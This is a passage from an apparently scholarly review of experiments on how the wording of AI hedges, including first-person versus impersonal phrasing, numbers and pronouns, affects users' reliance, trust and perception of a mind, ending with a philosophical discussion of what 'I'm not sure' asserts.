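The impersonal hedge cut agreement by 13.8 points, which was significant, and the first-person hedge cut it by 6.1 points, which was not. These results don't establish that "It's unclear" works and "I'm not sure" doesn't, just as the previous comparison doesn't establish the opposite, because Kim and colleagues report no test of whether the drop in one group was larger than the drop in the other. The remaining rows don't consistently favour either hedge. The first-person hedge had the larger effect on confidence and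 web searches, and the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on time.

The last row is harder to explain. The first-person group was 8.9 points more accurate than the no-hedge group, yet its accuracy was only 2.1 points higher when the AI hedged than when it didn't. Much of the group's advantage must have come from unhedged answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the no-hedge group and 32.8% in the impersonal group.

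Perhaps a few answers beginning "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. That would fit their lower intention to use it. The first-person group may also have included more careful people by chance. Random assignment makes this less likely but can't rule it out with 92 participants.

The impersonal group may show the reverse. It agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. When a system hedges some answers, users may assume the others are reliable. One participant in the first-person group wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports a similar pattern in a different task. When a system hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the errors it didn't hedge, up from 56% when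 it never hedged. Both increases are small and could be due to chance.

### When a hedge stops helping

Kim and colleagues split each hedged group's results by whether the AI's answer was right, so that they could look at overreliance and underreliance separately. The figures are the percentages of participants' answers that were correct.

| Hedge | AI wrong: no hedge → hedge | AI right: no hedge → hedge | Break-even share |
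|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 43.6% → 52.0% (+8.4) | 92.2% → 89.2% (−3.0) | about 74% |
| Impersonal | 32.8% → 48.0% (+15.2) | 94.8% → 83.1% (−11.7) | about 57% |

Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers.

The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from the other two. It gives the value of *r*, the share of hedged answers that are right, at which the gains and losses cancel out. For the first-person hedge, the average gain per hedged answer is 8.4 × (1 − *r*) points and the average loss is 3.0 × *r* points. These are equal when *r* = 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0), or about 0.74. For the impersonal hedge, they are equal when *r* = 15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7), or about 0.57. When *r* is above these values, the hedge makes people less accurate.

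Suppose a system hedges 100 answers and 30 of them are right. The first-person hedge would lead to about 5.9 more correct responses on the 70 wrong answers and 0.9 fewer on the 30 right ones, a net gain of 5. The impersonal hedge would lead to 10.6 more and 3.5 fewer, a net gain of about 7. If 65 of the 100 were right instead, the first-person hedge would still produce a net gain of 1, but the impersonal hedge would produce a net loss of more than 2. On these numbers, the two hedges do equally well when about 44% of the hedged answers are right. The impersonal hedge does better below that share, and the first-person hedge does better above it.

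These estimates are weak because the analysis was exploratory, covered only four questions of each kind, and based each percentage on roughly 185 responses. If every response were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points for each change on wrong answers and about 3 points for each change on right ones. Shifting the first-person figures by one standard error in the unfavourable direction gives a gain of 3.4 points and a loss of 6.0, which puts the break-even share at 36%. Shifting them the other way removes the loss, so the hedge would help at any share. The same shifts give the impersonal hedge a break-even share between 41% and 70%. These ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't establish which hedge has the higher break-even share.

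Another problem with the first-person figure is that three of the four right answers used "guess" and none of the wrong ones did. "I would guess" commits the speaker to an answer, which may be why people rejected so few of the right answers with a first-person hedge. If every answer had used "it seems to me", the loss might have been larger and the break-even share lower.

Yes-or-no questions also make hedges look more useful than they would be for many other questions, because rejecting a wrong "Yes" automatically gives the right answer. Someone who rejects "1874" as the date of a bridge still has to find the real date.

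How a system compares with these shares depends on which answers it hedges. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped answers that two language models gave from their own knowledge by the hedges in them, and measured how often each group was right. Answers with "not sure" or "possibly" were right 28.3% of the time for a Qwen model and 30.0% for a Llama model, well below both break-even shares. Answers with "I believe" or "likely" were right 41.7% and 51.2% of the time. In that range either hedge would still help, but by less. But the Qwen model used no hedge in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of these were right, so many wrong answers had no hedge.

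The experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* shows that the benefit of hedging depends on where the hedges are placed. When the researchers hedged only the system's wrong turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for right ones. When the system placed the hedges itself, 69% of them fell on wrong turns. Acceptance dropped by 15.8 points on those turns and by 37 points on the right turns it had hedged by mistake. At those rates, every 100 hedges would lead people to accept about 11 fewer wrong turns and about 11 fewer right ones. These estimates are rough because the drops for the system's own hedges weren't statistically significant.

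All these calculations treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. In medicine, accepting a wrong answer could well be worse. If it were twice as bad, the break-even shares would rise to about 85% for the first-person hedge and 72% for the impersonal one.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system was often wrong and that its hedges were frequent and poorly calibrated, which may have affected the results. They also say people might behave differently when asking about their own symptoms, using a system repeatedly, or doing something more complex than answering yes or no, such as planning a trip. They consider their measures of time and source use less reliable than those from a supervised laboratory study. All participants were in the United States and the materials were in English, and speakers of other languages may read such hedges differently.

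The study's age is another limit. On average, participants described themselves as moderately familiar with language models and used them only a few times a month. People who now use chatbots every day may have learned to skim past "I'm not sure", or to take it more seriously.

### How participants explained the hedges

At the end, participants in the two hedged groups answered an open question about when and why the system expressed uncertainty. About 90% of the first-person group and 88% of the impersonal group said they had noticed the uncertainty, so any difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one hedge being easier to overlook.

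Participants' explanations differed in the direction expected from the research on human speakers. In the impersonal group, 51.5% mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. In the first-person group, 20.7% mentioned limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. "I'm not sure" seems to direct attention to the system, while "It's unclear" seems to direct it to the evidence or the question.

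Kim and colleagues report no significance tests for these percentages. The 20.7% and 7.4% correspond to 19 and 7 people, and a simple test of two proportions suggests that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p of about 0.01). The 10-point gap in the other kind of explanation could easily be due to chance. One researcher did the first round of sorting answers into categories, which leaves some room for judgement. Participants had also just read a question quoting an example of the hedge they had seen, so the wording was fresh in their minds.

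How users explain the uncertainty could affect whether they check the answer. A user who thinks the evidence conflicts might expect a web search to turn up the same conflict and settle for the AI's answer, while a user who blames the system has a reason to look elsewhere. Web searches increased more after first-person hedges (by 11.1 points) than after impersonal ones (by 7.7 points), but nobody tested whether that difference was statistically significant or whether people's explanations predicted what they did.

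Some participants thought the system hedged for reasons other than doubt about its answer. A few suspected that it was trying to seem more human or to protect its credibility. One thought it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong", and another supposed that its programming required a caveat on medical advice. People who read a hedge as a legal disclaimer have little reason to check one answer more carefully than another, whether the hedge is first-person or impersonal.

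## Other experiments on wording and reliance

Kim and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear" affect people's reliance on AI answers differently. Other researchers have measured how people react to differently worded AI answers, but most varied something other than the grammatical subject or measured something other than reliance.

### Paired phrases in a trivia game

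*Relying on the Unreliable* comes closest to a second test. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI answer, and list how many chose to rely on the system after each of about a hundred openings. Some of the openings can be paired because they express roughly the same degree of certainty, but only one of the two refers to the speaker.

| First-person opening | Relied | Impersonal opening | Relied |
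|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe" | 4% | "It is not clear, maybe" | 8% |
| "I cannot confidently say, maybe" | 4% | "It's impossible to say with certainty, maybe" | 0% |
| "I'm not absolutely certain, maybe" | 8% | "It's hard to be absolutely certain, maybe" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure" | 52% | "It seems likely" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain" | 64% | "It is likely" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident" | 72% | "With fair degree of confidence" | 72% |
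| "I am certain" | 96% | "It is certain" | 92% |

Every gap is either zero or four points, and four points is one person out of 25. The first-person opening has the higher percentage in two pairs, the impersonal one does in two, and three are tied. Other pairings would give similar results. The thirty or so openings that start with "I" and lead up to "maybe" average about 5%, and so do the six that start with "It's" or "It is".

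This is weak evidence against a large effect of the pronoun, because one would have been hard to detect in this game. Participants who didn't want to rely on the system could say, without penalty, that they would look the answer up later. Almost everyone did so after any strong hedge, so a pronoun that made people warier could hardly have lowered reliance further. Similarly, where reliance was already near 100%, a pronoun that made people more trusting could hardly have raised it.

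The word "maybe" also produces much of the effect at the low end. "Maybe it's" on its own got 16%. Adding "I'm not sure" before it lowered that to 4%, so the first-person part accounts for at most 12 points.

Differences have more room to show in the middle of the scale, but the figures there are erratic. "It is likely" got 68% and "It is probable" got 24%, though they mean nearly the same thing. "It's very likely" got 56%, less than "It is likely". Even identical wording gave different results. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the list, at 0% and 8%, and the version with "I'm" got 20%. A pronoun effect of ten points would be undetectable in this much noise.

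A simple calculation gives the same answer. Each participant judged roughly one question per opening. Even if everyone who treated two openings differently did so in the same direction, six of the 25 participants would have to do so before chance became an unlikely explanation, which is a gap of 24 percentage points.

Most of the pairs also differ in more than the subject. "I'm fairly certain" and "It is likely" have different key words, and only "I am certain" and "It is certain" differ in the subject alone. The list doesn't cover numbers, because Zhou and colleagues left out expressions that were mainly numerical, such as "Confidence: 90%", which didn't fit the style of the others.

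### "I" against "the system"

A chatbot can describe itself as uncertain without using "I", as in "The system isn't sure." This phrasing isn't impersonal, because it names who is uncertain. Comparing it with "I'm not sure" would test the effect of the first-person pronoun separately from the effect of naming who is uncertain.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated language model that called itself "I" with one that called itself "The system", using 1,530 adults in the United States. The model answered either in text alone or in text and speech. A similar earlier experiment, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), had 2,165 participants. These samples are several times larger than Kim and colleagues', but the experiments varied how a system refers to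 itself in general, not how it expresses uncertainty. A user might like "I" in "I found three clinics near you" and dislike it in "I'm not sure".

The opposite design keeps "I" and removes the hedge. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot called HERB that told people, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." People trusted the robot less after hearing this, and the researchers suspected that "I think" was the cause. In a follow-up with 52 users, HERB instead said, "I know the best way of doing the task."

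The more assertive sentence didn't restore trust. Participants rated the two versions similarly, and several explained that the robot had been wrong. Both versions use "I", so the comparison isolates the strength of the claim, though imperfectly, because the researchers reused the earlier data for the "I think" version instead of assigning new participants to both. Still, people may have been reacting to the robot's mistake, and might have trusted it less however it had introduced its plan.

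### Numbers against words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of numbers with words. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly each looked at a screenshot of someone else's conversation with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dosage of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one.

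Some screenshots had no indication of reliability, and some had only source icons. The rest expressed high or low confidence in one of four ways:

- a percentage under the answer, either 85% or 30%
- a high- or low-confidence label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- source icons together with a sentence, such as "Plant experts agree" for high confidence or a remark that few sources give the same instructions for low confidence

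Participants rated answers with high confidence as more accurate than answers with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). The gap was statistically significant but tiny, about a sixth of the typical spread between participants. It didn't vary significantly with the format. On this evidence, replacing "low confidence" with "30%" doesn't make people much more or less sceptical of an answer, although even an experiment this large can miss small differences between formats.

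The format did affect trust a little. Averaged over high and low confidence, participants trusted answers with percentages less than answers with labels. This is surprising in view of the interviews that Warren and colleagues had held with eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. (Some objected that a percentage is vague unless one knows how the system worked it out.)

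The interviews may also explain why "30%" had so little effect. Some of the eight interviewees took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between interpretations during one conversation. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. A percentage is more precise than "not sure", but people can still misunderstand what the uncertainty is about.

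None of this concerns the pronoun. The percentages and labels don't refer to a speaker, and the worded cues are all impersonal except the low-confidence sentence for the medical question, which includes "the sources I checked". Since "I" appears only with that topic, nobody could separate its effect from people's general caution about medical answers. The worded cues also describe agreement among sources, so they differ from the percentages in what the uncertainty is about as well as in form.

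Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one, which fits the complaints about HERB. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one, and high confidence in a wrong answer made the fall larger. All these figures are ratings, and participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the study measures trust in a chatbot rather than reliance on it.

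### The same hedge in different surroundings

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reused the trivia game to test whether people react differently to the same phrase in different contexts. They ran three experiments with 50 new participants each, and every participant played with more than one AI agent.

In one experiment, two agents used the same mix of confident, moderate and doubtful phrases, but one began half of its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised reliance by 1.7% on average (range 0.1% to 2.9%), although they have nothing to do with whether an answer is right.

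The results don't suggest that the word "I" explains the greetings' effect on reliance, even though four of the five greetings contain it. "Thank you for the question!", which has no "I", raised reliance by 1.1%, while "I'm here to help" raised it by only 0.1%.

The abstract gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on systems they see as more competent. This comes from grouping participants by how their opinions of the greeting agent and the other agent differed. The experiment didn't manipulate perceived competence, so the figure can't show that it causes reliance. Participants may have rated an agent as competent because they already felt inclined to rely on it.

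Another experiment compared an agent that was usually very confident with one that was usually doubtful. Both also used twenty moderate phrases, such as "I believe it's", and people relied on these significantly less when they came from the confident agent. Presumably, "I believe it's" sounds less confident after a series of "I'm certain" answers than after a series of "It could be" answers. The figures in the original list, including the 64% for "I believe it's", are therefore not fixed properties of the phrases. People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation.

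Experience with a system's mistakes also changes how people interpret its hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues ran three further versions of the game, each with 25 new people and 50 rounds. This time participants saw the whole answer and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and kept the same score if they looked the answer up.

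In the version where the system was confident only when right and doubtful only when wrong, people soon learned to trust the wording. After 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones. (To remove careless participants, the researchers had excluded the fifth with the lowest scores, which probably made these figures look better.)

The other two versions each contained five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds. When these were right answers worded with doubt, people recovered completely and made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. When they were wrong answers worded with confidence, people made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the wording had become reliable again. This second group also relied on answers worded with doubt slightly more often than people in the original experiment (9% against 3%), though none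 of those answers was right.

Five misplaced claims of certainty did more lasting damage to people's decisions than any change of pronoun has in experiments so far, so the choice between "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear" looks secondary for a developer.

### Hedges in recorded conversations

All the studies above put people in artificial situations, but Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at what users wrote after 489,283 real chatbot responses, in conversations that people had shared or agreed to make available. For replies to verifiable claims, a language model recorded whether the user accepted the claim, asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking"), or disputed it ("challenging"). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of these cases.

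Hedged responses tended to come before both checking and disagreement, with a slight tilt towards checking. This is roughly what one would want from a hedge, since it suggests that users ask for support instead of simply disagreeing. But the data are observational, and chatbots may hedge most on hard or disputed questions, where users would probably query the answer anyway. The transcripts also don't record web searches, so a user who read "I'm not sure" and looked the answer up elsewhere could count as having accepted it.

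Biswas and Lin detected hedges by matching text patterns and treated them all as one category, without distinguishing "I'm not sure" from "It's unclear". Splitting that category by grammatical subject would be an easy way to check whether the pronoun matters outside the laboratory. This wouldn't prove cause and effect, because a chatbot may use "I'm not sure" for different questions than "It's unclear", but the sample is large enough to reveal even a small association.

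### Languages that leave out the pronoun

Zhou and colleagues note that hedging differs between languages, and that their participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* were all in the United States. The contrast between "I" and "it" is partly a feature of English. Spanish speakers usually say "no estoy seguro" without a pronoun, but the verb form still shows that the speaker is the one who is unsure. A Spanish version of these experiments could therefore compare first-person and impersonal phrasing without using a word for "I".

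Japanese verbs don't change with grammatical person. "Wakarimasen" can mean that the speaker or somebody else doesn't know, and listeners work out which from the context. If a chatbot uses it, the reader has to decide whether the system is describing itself. Researchers could add an explicit "I", but it would often sound emphatic, and the emphasis might change people's reactions as much as the first person does. Results from English may therefore not carry over to languages like Japanese.

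### How much has been replicated

The best-supported finding is that hedges make people less willing to accept an AI answer, because Kim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both observed it in different tasks. The size of the effect varies widely. In the trivia game, strong hedges led about 90% of people to look up the answer, which they couldn't see. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment could see the AI's answers and still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged ones. The trivia game probably exaggerates how cautious a hedge makes people in ordinary use.

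Repeated evidence also suggests that a phrase's effect depends on what the system said before, though most of it comes from one research team and one game.

The claim that "I" itself lowers reliance has much weaker support. Kim and colleagues compared hedges with and without personal pronouns and found no significant difference in agreement between the two groups. The groups differed significantly only in intention to use the system, and that result rests on a single experiment. In discussing its greeting experiment, *REL-A.I* nevertheless cites the study as showing that people rely less on hedges with personal pronouns than on hedges without them.

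None of these experiments varies both the pronoun and the use of a number in an AI's answer, so the four-way comparison of "I'm not sure", "It's not certain", "I'm 30% sure" and "It's 30% certain" remains to be done. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap in agreement as small as the 2.8 points in Kim and colleagues' study, researchers would need about 3,650 answers per group, or roughly 450 people answering eight questions each, even if each person's answers were independent. Kim and colleagues had just over 90 people in each of the two groups.

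## Whether saying "I" makes a system seem to have a mind

In 1993 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised designers to keep the word "I" out of their software. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists similar advice in papers from 2023 and 2024. The aim is to prevent anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as a mind or feelings, to something nonhuman.

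The advice assumes that users make a series of inferences. Someone who asks about the bridge and reads "I'm not sure, but 1874" would make them in this order:

1. The word "I" refers to a speaker.
2. This speaker has mental states, such as doubt and knowledge.
3. The speaker therefore deserves more trust (or less) than a mere machine would.

Saying "I" doesn't always make a system seem to have a mind, and users may not trust a system even if it does seem to have one. A parking meter that displays "I am out of order" doesn't convince anyone that it has a mind. A user might also believe that a chatbot has feelings and still not trust it to get a date right.

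### From "I" to a speaker

In July 2024, Cheng and colleagues showed 350 people in the United States four AI answers each and asked them to highlight whatever seemed humanlike, say why, and rewrite the answer to make it less humanlike. Participants almost always treated "I" as a sign that the system had a sense of self. They reacted similarly to "we", and one wrote that a system using it "is categorizing itself with humans".

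But participants were instructed to look for humanlike wording, and "sense of self" was one of five reasons they could choose from. The result shows that people recognize "I" as humanlike when asked about it. They may not infer a self when they are only looking up a fact, such as when a bridge was built.

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were reading to find an answer, and more of them blamed the system's own limitations after first-person hedges than after impersonal ones. But people can blame a machine's limitations without thinking it has a mind, as they do when a calculator can't display a long number.

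### From a speaker to a mind

Cohn and colleagues (2024) compared "I" with "the system" by having each participant ask 20 prepared questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and was otherwise worded the same. About half of the participants also heard the answers in a computer-generated voice. Participants then rated the system's authenticity, humanism, awareness, realism and competence, for a total of up to 25 points.

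The pronoun had no significant effect on this total. The voice raised it by about 0.7 points, which shows that the questionnaire could detect a difference that small. The pronoun groups were as large as the voice groups, so the experiment would probably have detected a pronoun effect of half a point or more.

The experiment by Cohn and colleagues is less informative about hedges, because "I found" reports an action, while "I'm not sure" reports a state of mind. They also point out that participants may have ignored an opening they saw twenty times, whereas the voice continued through the whole answer.

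In their 2026 paper, Cohn and colleagues compared four generations and again found that speech made the system seem more humanlike but "I" had no overall effect. This paper shares several authors and both manipulations with the earlier one, so it may not be independent evidence. Participants aged 18 to 26 consistently rated the system as less humanlike, natural and conscious than older participants did, but "I" didn't affect one generation more than another.

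Kim and colleagues' experiment tests hedges more directly. Participants rated how humanlike the system was on four items, each from 1 to 5. The average was 3.07 in the group that saw no hedges, 3.00 in the first-person group and 3.13 in the impersonal group. None of these differences was significant. Judging by the standard errors, first-person hedges could plausibly make a system seem anywhere from 0.4 points less humanlike than impersonal ones to 0.2 points more, so a large increase is unlikely.

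A questionnaire can also miss responses that people don't reflect on. Kim and colleagues note that people can start assigning social attributes to machines without being aware of it. Earlier researchers found that people apply politeness norms and gender stereotypes to computers. Someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit may still rate it as a machine when asked.

Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study described the system in words normally used for people. One participant in the first-person group called it "he". Another participant wrote that it "doesn't want to risk being wrong", and a third supposed that it "wanted us to do further research". These comments are weak evidence that the participants believed the system had a mind, because people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

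The words people use for a system could help researchers measure whether they see a mind in it, without asking them directly. In a study of Amazon Echo reviews that Cohn and colleagues describe, users who treated the device more socially were more likely to call it "she" or "Alexa" than "it" or "Echo". Researchers could count such words in what people write after reading first-person and impersonal hedges.

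### From a mind to trust

In Cohn and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people who found the system more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy. Each extra point on the 25-point humanlikeness score was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of a higher trust rating. This is only a correlation, and one of the five traits in the score was competence, which is a good reason to trust a system whether or not it seems human.

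The voice is a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. It made the system seem more humanlike and its answers seem more accurate, but had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall.

Users can attribute different kinds of mental states to a machine. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. A single score for humanlikeness can mix the two, although believing that a chatbot reasons well gives a user an obvious reason to accept its date for the bridge and believing that it has emotions does not.

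Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied four traits separately. Each of 115 participants had 18 interactions with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two traits. For about half of the participants these were warmth and competence, and for the rest they were cognitive empathy (inferring what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The table shows how much ratings on seven-point scales rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

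| Trait | Humanlikeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |

Humanlikeness and trust can therefore change separately. Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no significant effect on humanlikeness. Affective empathy affected humanlikeness, though less strongly than competence affected trust, and had no significant effect on trust. Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since first-person hedges reduced people's intention to use the system without making it seem more or less humanlike.

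Kadambi and colleagues didn't vary the pronoun. An instruction to be warmer changes many words at once, possibly including "I". Their participants were also mostly young, averaging 21 years old. But the large effect of warmth suggests that friendly additions to a hedge could matter more than its pronoun. "I'm afraid I'm not sure, but I'd love to help you find out!" might well seem more humanlike than "I'm not sure", although both contain "I".

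A pronoun can also affect trust without making a system seem more human. In Cohn and colleagues' 2024 experiment, "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that the detailed medication answers sounded like an expert's, while "I" made career advice sound subjective. This resembles the reversal between the expert and the novice in the football study by Juanchich and colleagues. Averaged over all five topics, "I" had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or risk.

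Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering alternatives to "I", citing the result for medication. The result for careers would support the opposite advice.

Kim and colleagues describe another experiment in which the pronoun mattered. Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) tested a system called ShapeBot that explained its recommendations with either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and they also compared "thinks" with "knows". Both choices affected how much people relied on the system. Since "I think" and "ShapeBot thinks" both mention thinking, the mention of a mental state can't explain the difference between them. The difference could arise because "I" involves the reader, or because it is odd for a system to refer to itself by name.

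### How people describe AI systems

A chatbot's answer "I think it was 1874" and a journalist's sentence "The chatbot thinks it was 1874" both use a word for a mental state, but only the first is the system's own output. Experiments on descriptions like the journalist's can't show whether a system seems to have a mind when its own answers contain "I".

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people trust a product more when its description uses humanlike language. The paper distinguishes four overlapping classes of such language. For example, describing a computer as "deciding" presents it as both an agent and something that thinks. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the humanlike descriptions had no overall effect on people's judgements of the products, though effects may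 depend on the technology and the wording.

Hou and colleagues ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or an edited version. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the edited version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

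The humanlike wording had little or no effect on these opinions. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so they could find evidence that there was no effect rather than just fail to detect one. Another group's views did change after they read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which shows that an hour or less of reading can shift answers on this survey.

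None of the five groups of questions covered whether AI systems have thoughts or feelings, so a reader could have come to believe that they do without changing any answer about jobs or safety testing. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) addresses that question, and as its title indicates, the way people present a language model affects which mental capacities others see in it. However, presenting a system as a companion is a much larger change than replacing a few verbs, and larger still than changing one pronoun in a hedge.

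### What remains when "I" is gone

Removing "I" leaves many other humanlike features in an answer. Cheng and colleagues mention conversational phrases such as "how are you doing?" and friendly ones such as "happy to help!", citing a taxonomy of humanlike language by DeVrio and colleagues (2025) and other work. In Cheng and colleagues' own study, two people judged each of 700 AI answers. At least one judge saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of the answers, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%.

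Participants saw expressions of uncertainty as one sign of a mind, even without a pronoun. They pointed to "maybe" and even to "Confidence: 100%", which to them suggested "some degree of sentience" and an ability to consider how likely the system was to be right. By that standard, all five versions of the bridge answer contain something humanlike. The table applies Cheng and colleagues' list of edits to these versions.

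| Wording | What participants might have removed |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but 1874" | the pronoun, the word for a state of mind, the hedge |
| "It's unclear, but 1874" | the hedge |
| "I'm 30% sure it was 1874" | the pronoun, the word for a state of mind, the stated confidence |
| "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" | the stated probability |
| Track-record statement | the system's evaluation of its own abilities |

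The impersonal wordings contain fewer of these features, but the study didn't compare these sentences, and one feature might matter more than two others combined. Participants also thought that mistakes made a system seem human. A track-record statement that the system is wrong 70% of the time could have the same effect, even though it describes the system impersonally.

Replacing "I" can also change what a sentence means. One AI answer included "I can't be benevolent and dictator". One participant changed the beginning to "An AI chatbot cannot", which makes the sentence about chatbots, while another wrote "It is impossible to", which makes it about dictators. A developer removing "I" from "I'm not sure" has the same choice between "It's unclear" and "This system isn't sure", which still attributes a state of mind to the system. Some replacements barely help, such as one participant's change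 from "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI", which still implies that the system had a childhood.

Few researchers have tested whether such edits work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, Cheng and colleagues found only five that measured whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. In their own study, they collected possible edits but didn't test whether the edited answers seemed less humanlike to new readers or whether people relied on them less. The effect of an edit may also change over time, because what people consider humanlike depends on what they are used to. One participant flagged "Great!" as humanlike but added that many AI systems begin their answers this way, so it didn't seem very humanlike after all. Another called "I" inherently human, "though it could be different someday".

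Some edits would also make answers less useful. Participants often added uncertainty to opinions, for instance by changing "should" to "may be best", but often deleted it from factual matters. One edit turned an AI answer that guessed at dog breeds with "maybe" and "probably" into a flat statement that all three breeds were very popular in the UK. The same kind of edit would turn "There is a 30% chance it was 1874" into "It was 1874", which may sound more like a machine but hides a 70% chance that the date is wrong.

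## What each sentence claims about the speaker and the world

The participants who looked for humanlike wording in AI answers found signs of a mind in impersonal hedges as well as in "I". Whether the sentences themselves imply a mind is a separate question about meaning. Philosophers of language have debated it for decades, but they have nearly always considered only human speakers.

### Does "I'm not sure" report a state of mind?

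Grammatically, "I'm not sure" resembles "I'm not tall", which describes the speaker. If "I'm not sure" also describes the speaker, then "I'm not sure, but 1874" makes one claim about the speaker's mind and another about the bridge. Alternatively, the speaker may be talking only about the bridge, and "I'm not sure" may just weaken that claim.

Urmson's *Parenthetical verbs* (1952) is a classic source for the weakening view. A parenthetical verb is one that speakers can insert in the middle or at the end of a sentence, as in "The bridge opened, I believe, in 1874." According to Urmson, whom Freitag quotes in *Wittgenstein on "I believe"*, the function of "I believe" is "to modify or to weaken the claim to truth". Urmson denied that such phrases are "psychological descriptions", as Freitag notes in another paper. The way people reply supports him. A friend who answers "No, you're wrong" is disputing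 the date, not whether the speaker believes it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein called "I believe that p" a "hesitant assertion" of the claim p. Freitag reconstructs his view by comparing belief with promising. Someone who says "I promise to come to your party" makes a promise instead of describing one. On this view, someone who says "I believe it's raining" likewise expresses a belief instead of reporting it, and the belief is about the weather, not the speaker. "He believes it's raining" and "I believed it was raining" are ordinary reports.

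Freitag and Urmson explain the weakness differently. Urmson holds that "I believe" directly weakens a claim about the weather. Freitag holds that the speaker directly expresses only a belief, and that listeners infer a claim about the weather because the remark would otherwise be beside the point. A claim that listeners have to infer carries fewer obligations than one the speaker states outright. Speakers can also cancel such inferences, as in "I intend to come to your party, but I can't promise it."

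The sentence "If I believe that it will rain, I'll take an umbrella" is a problem for the expression view. The speaker isn't expressing a belief in rain, because the sentence leaves open whether the speaker has one. But if the speaker adds "I believe that it will rain", it follows that the speaker will take an umbrella, and this inference requires "I believe" to mean the same in both sentences. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach objection. Freitag replies that the words keep their meaning but have two uses, expressing a belief and reporting one. People report their own mental states when they talk to a psychologist, for instance, or when they infer a wish from a recording of their brain activity.

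Which use of "I'm not sure" is more natural for a chatbot often depends on the user's question. If the user asks "When did the bridge open?", the reply "I'm not sure, but 1874" is mainly an answer about the bridge. If the user asks "How sure are you?", "I'm not sure" is the whole answer, and it sounds like a report of the chatbot's own uncertainty.

Taken literally, "I'm not sure" means only that the speaker lacks sureness, which is also true of objects without minds. It sounds like a claim about a mind because it suggests that the speaker has considered the matter and is in doubt. "I'm 30% sure" literally attributes a degree of sureness to the speaker. A developer who replaces "I'm not sure" with "I'm 30% sure" to be more precise about the world also makes a stronger claim about the system.

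### What a hedge weakens

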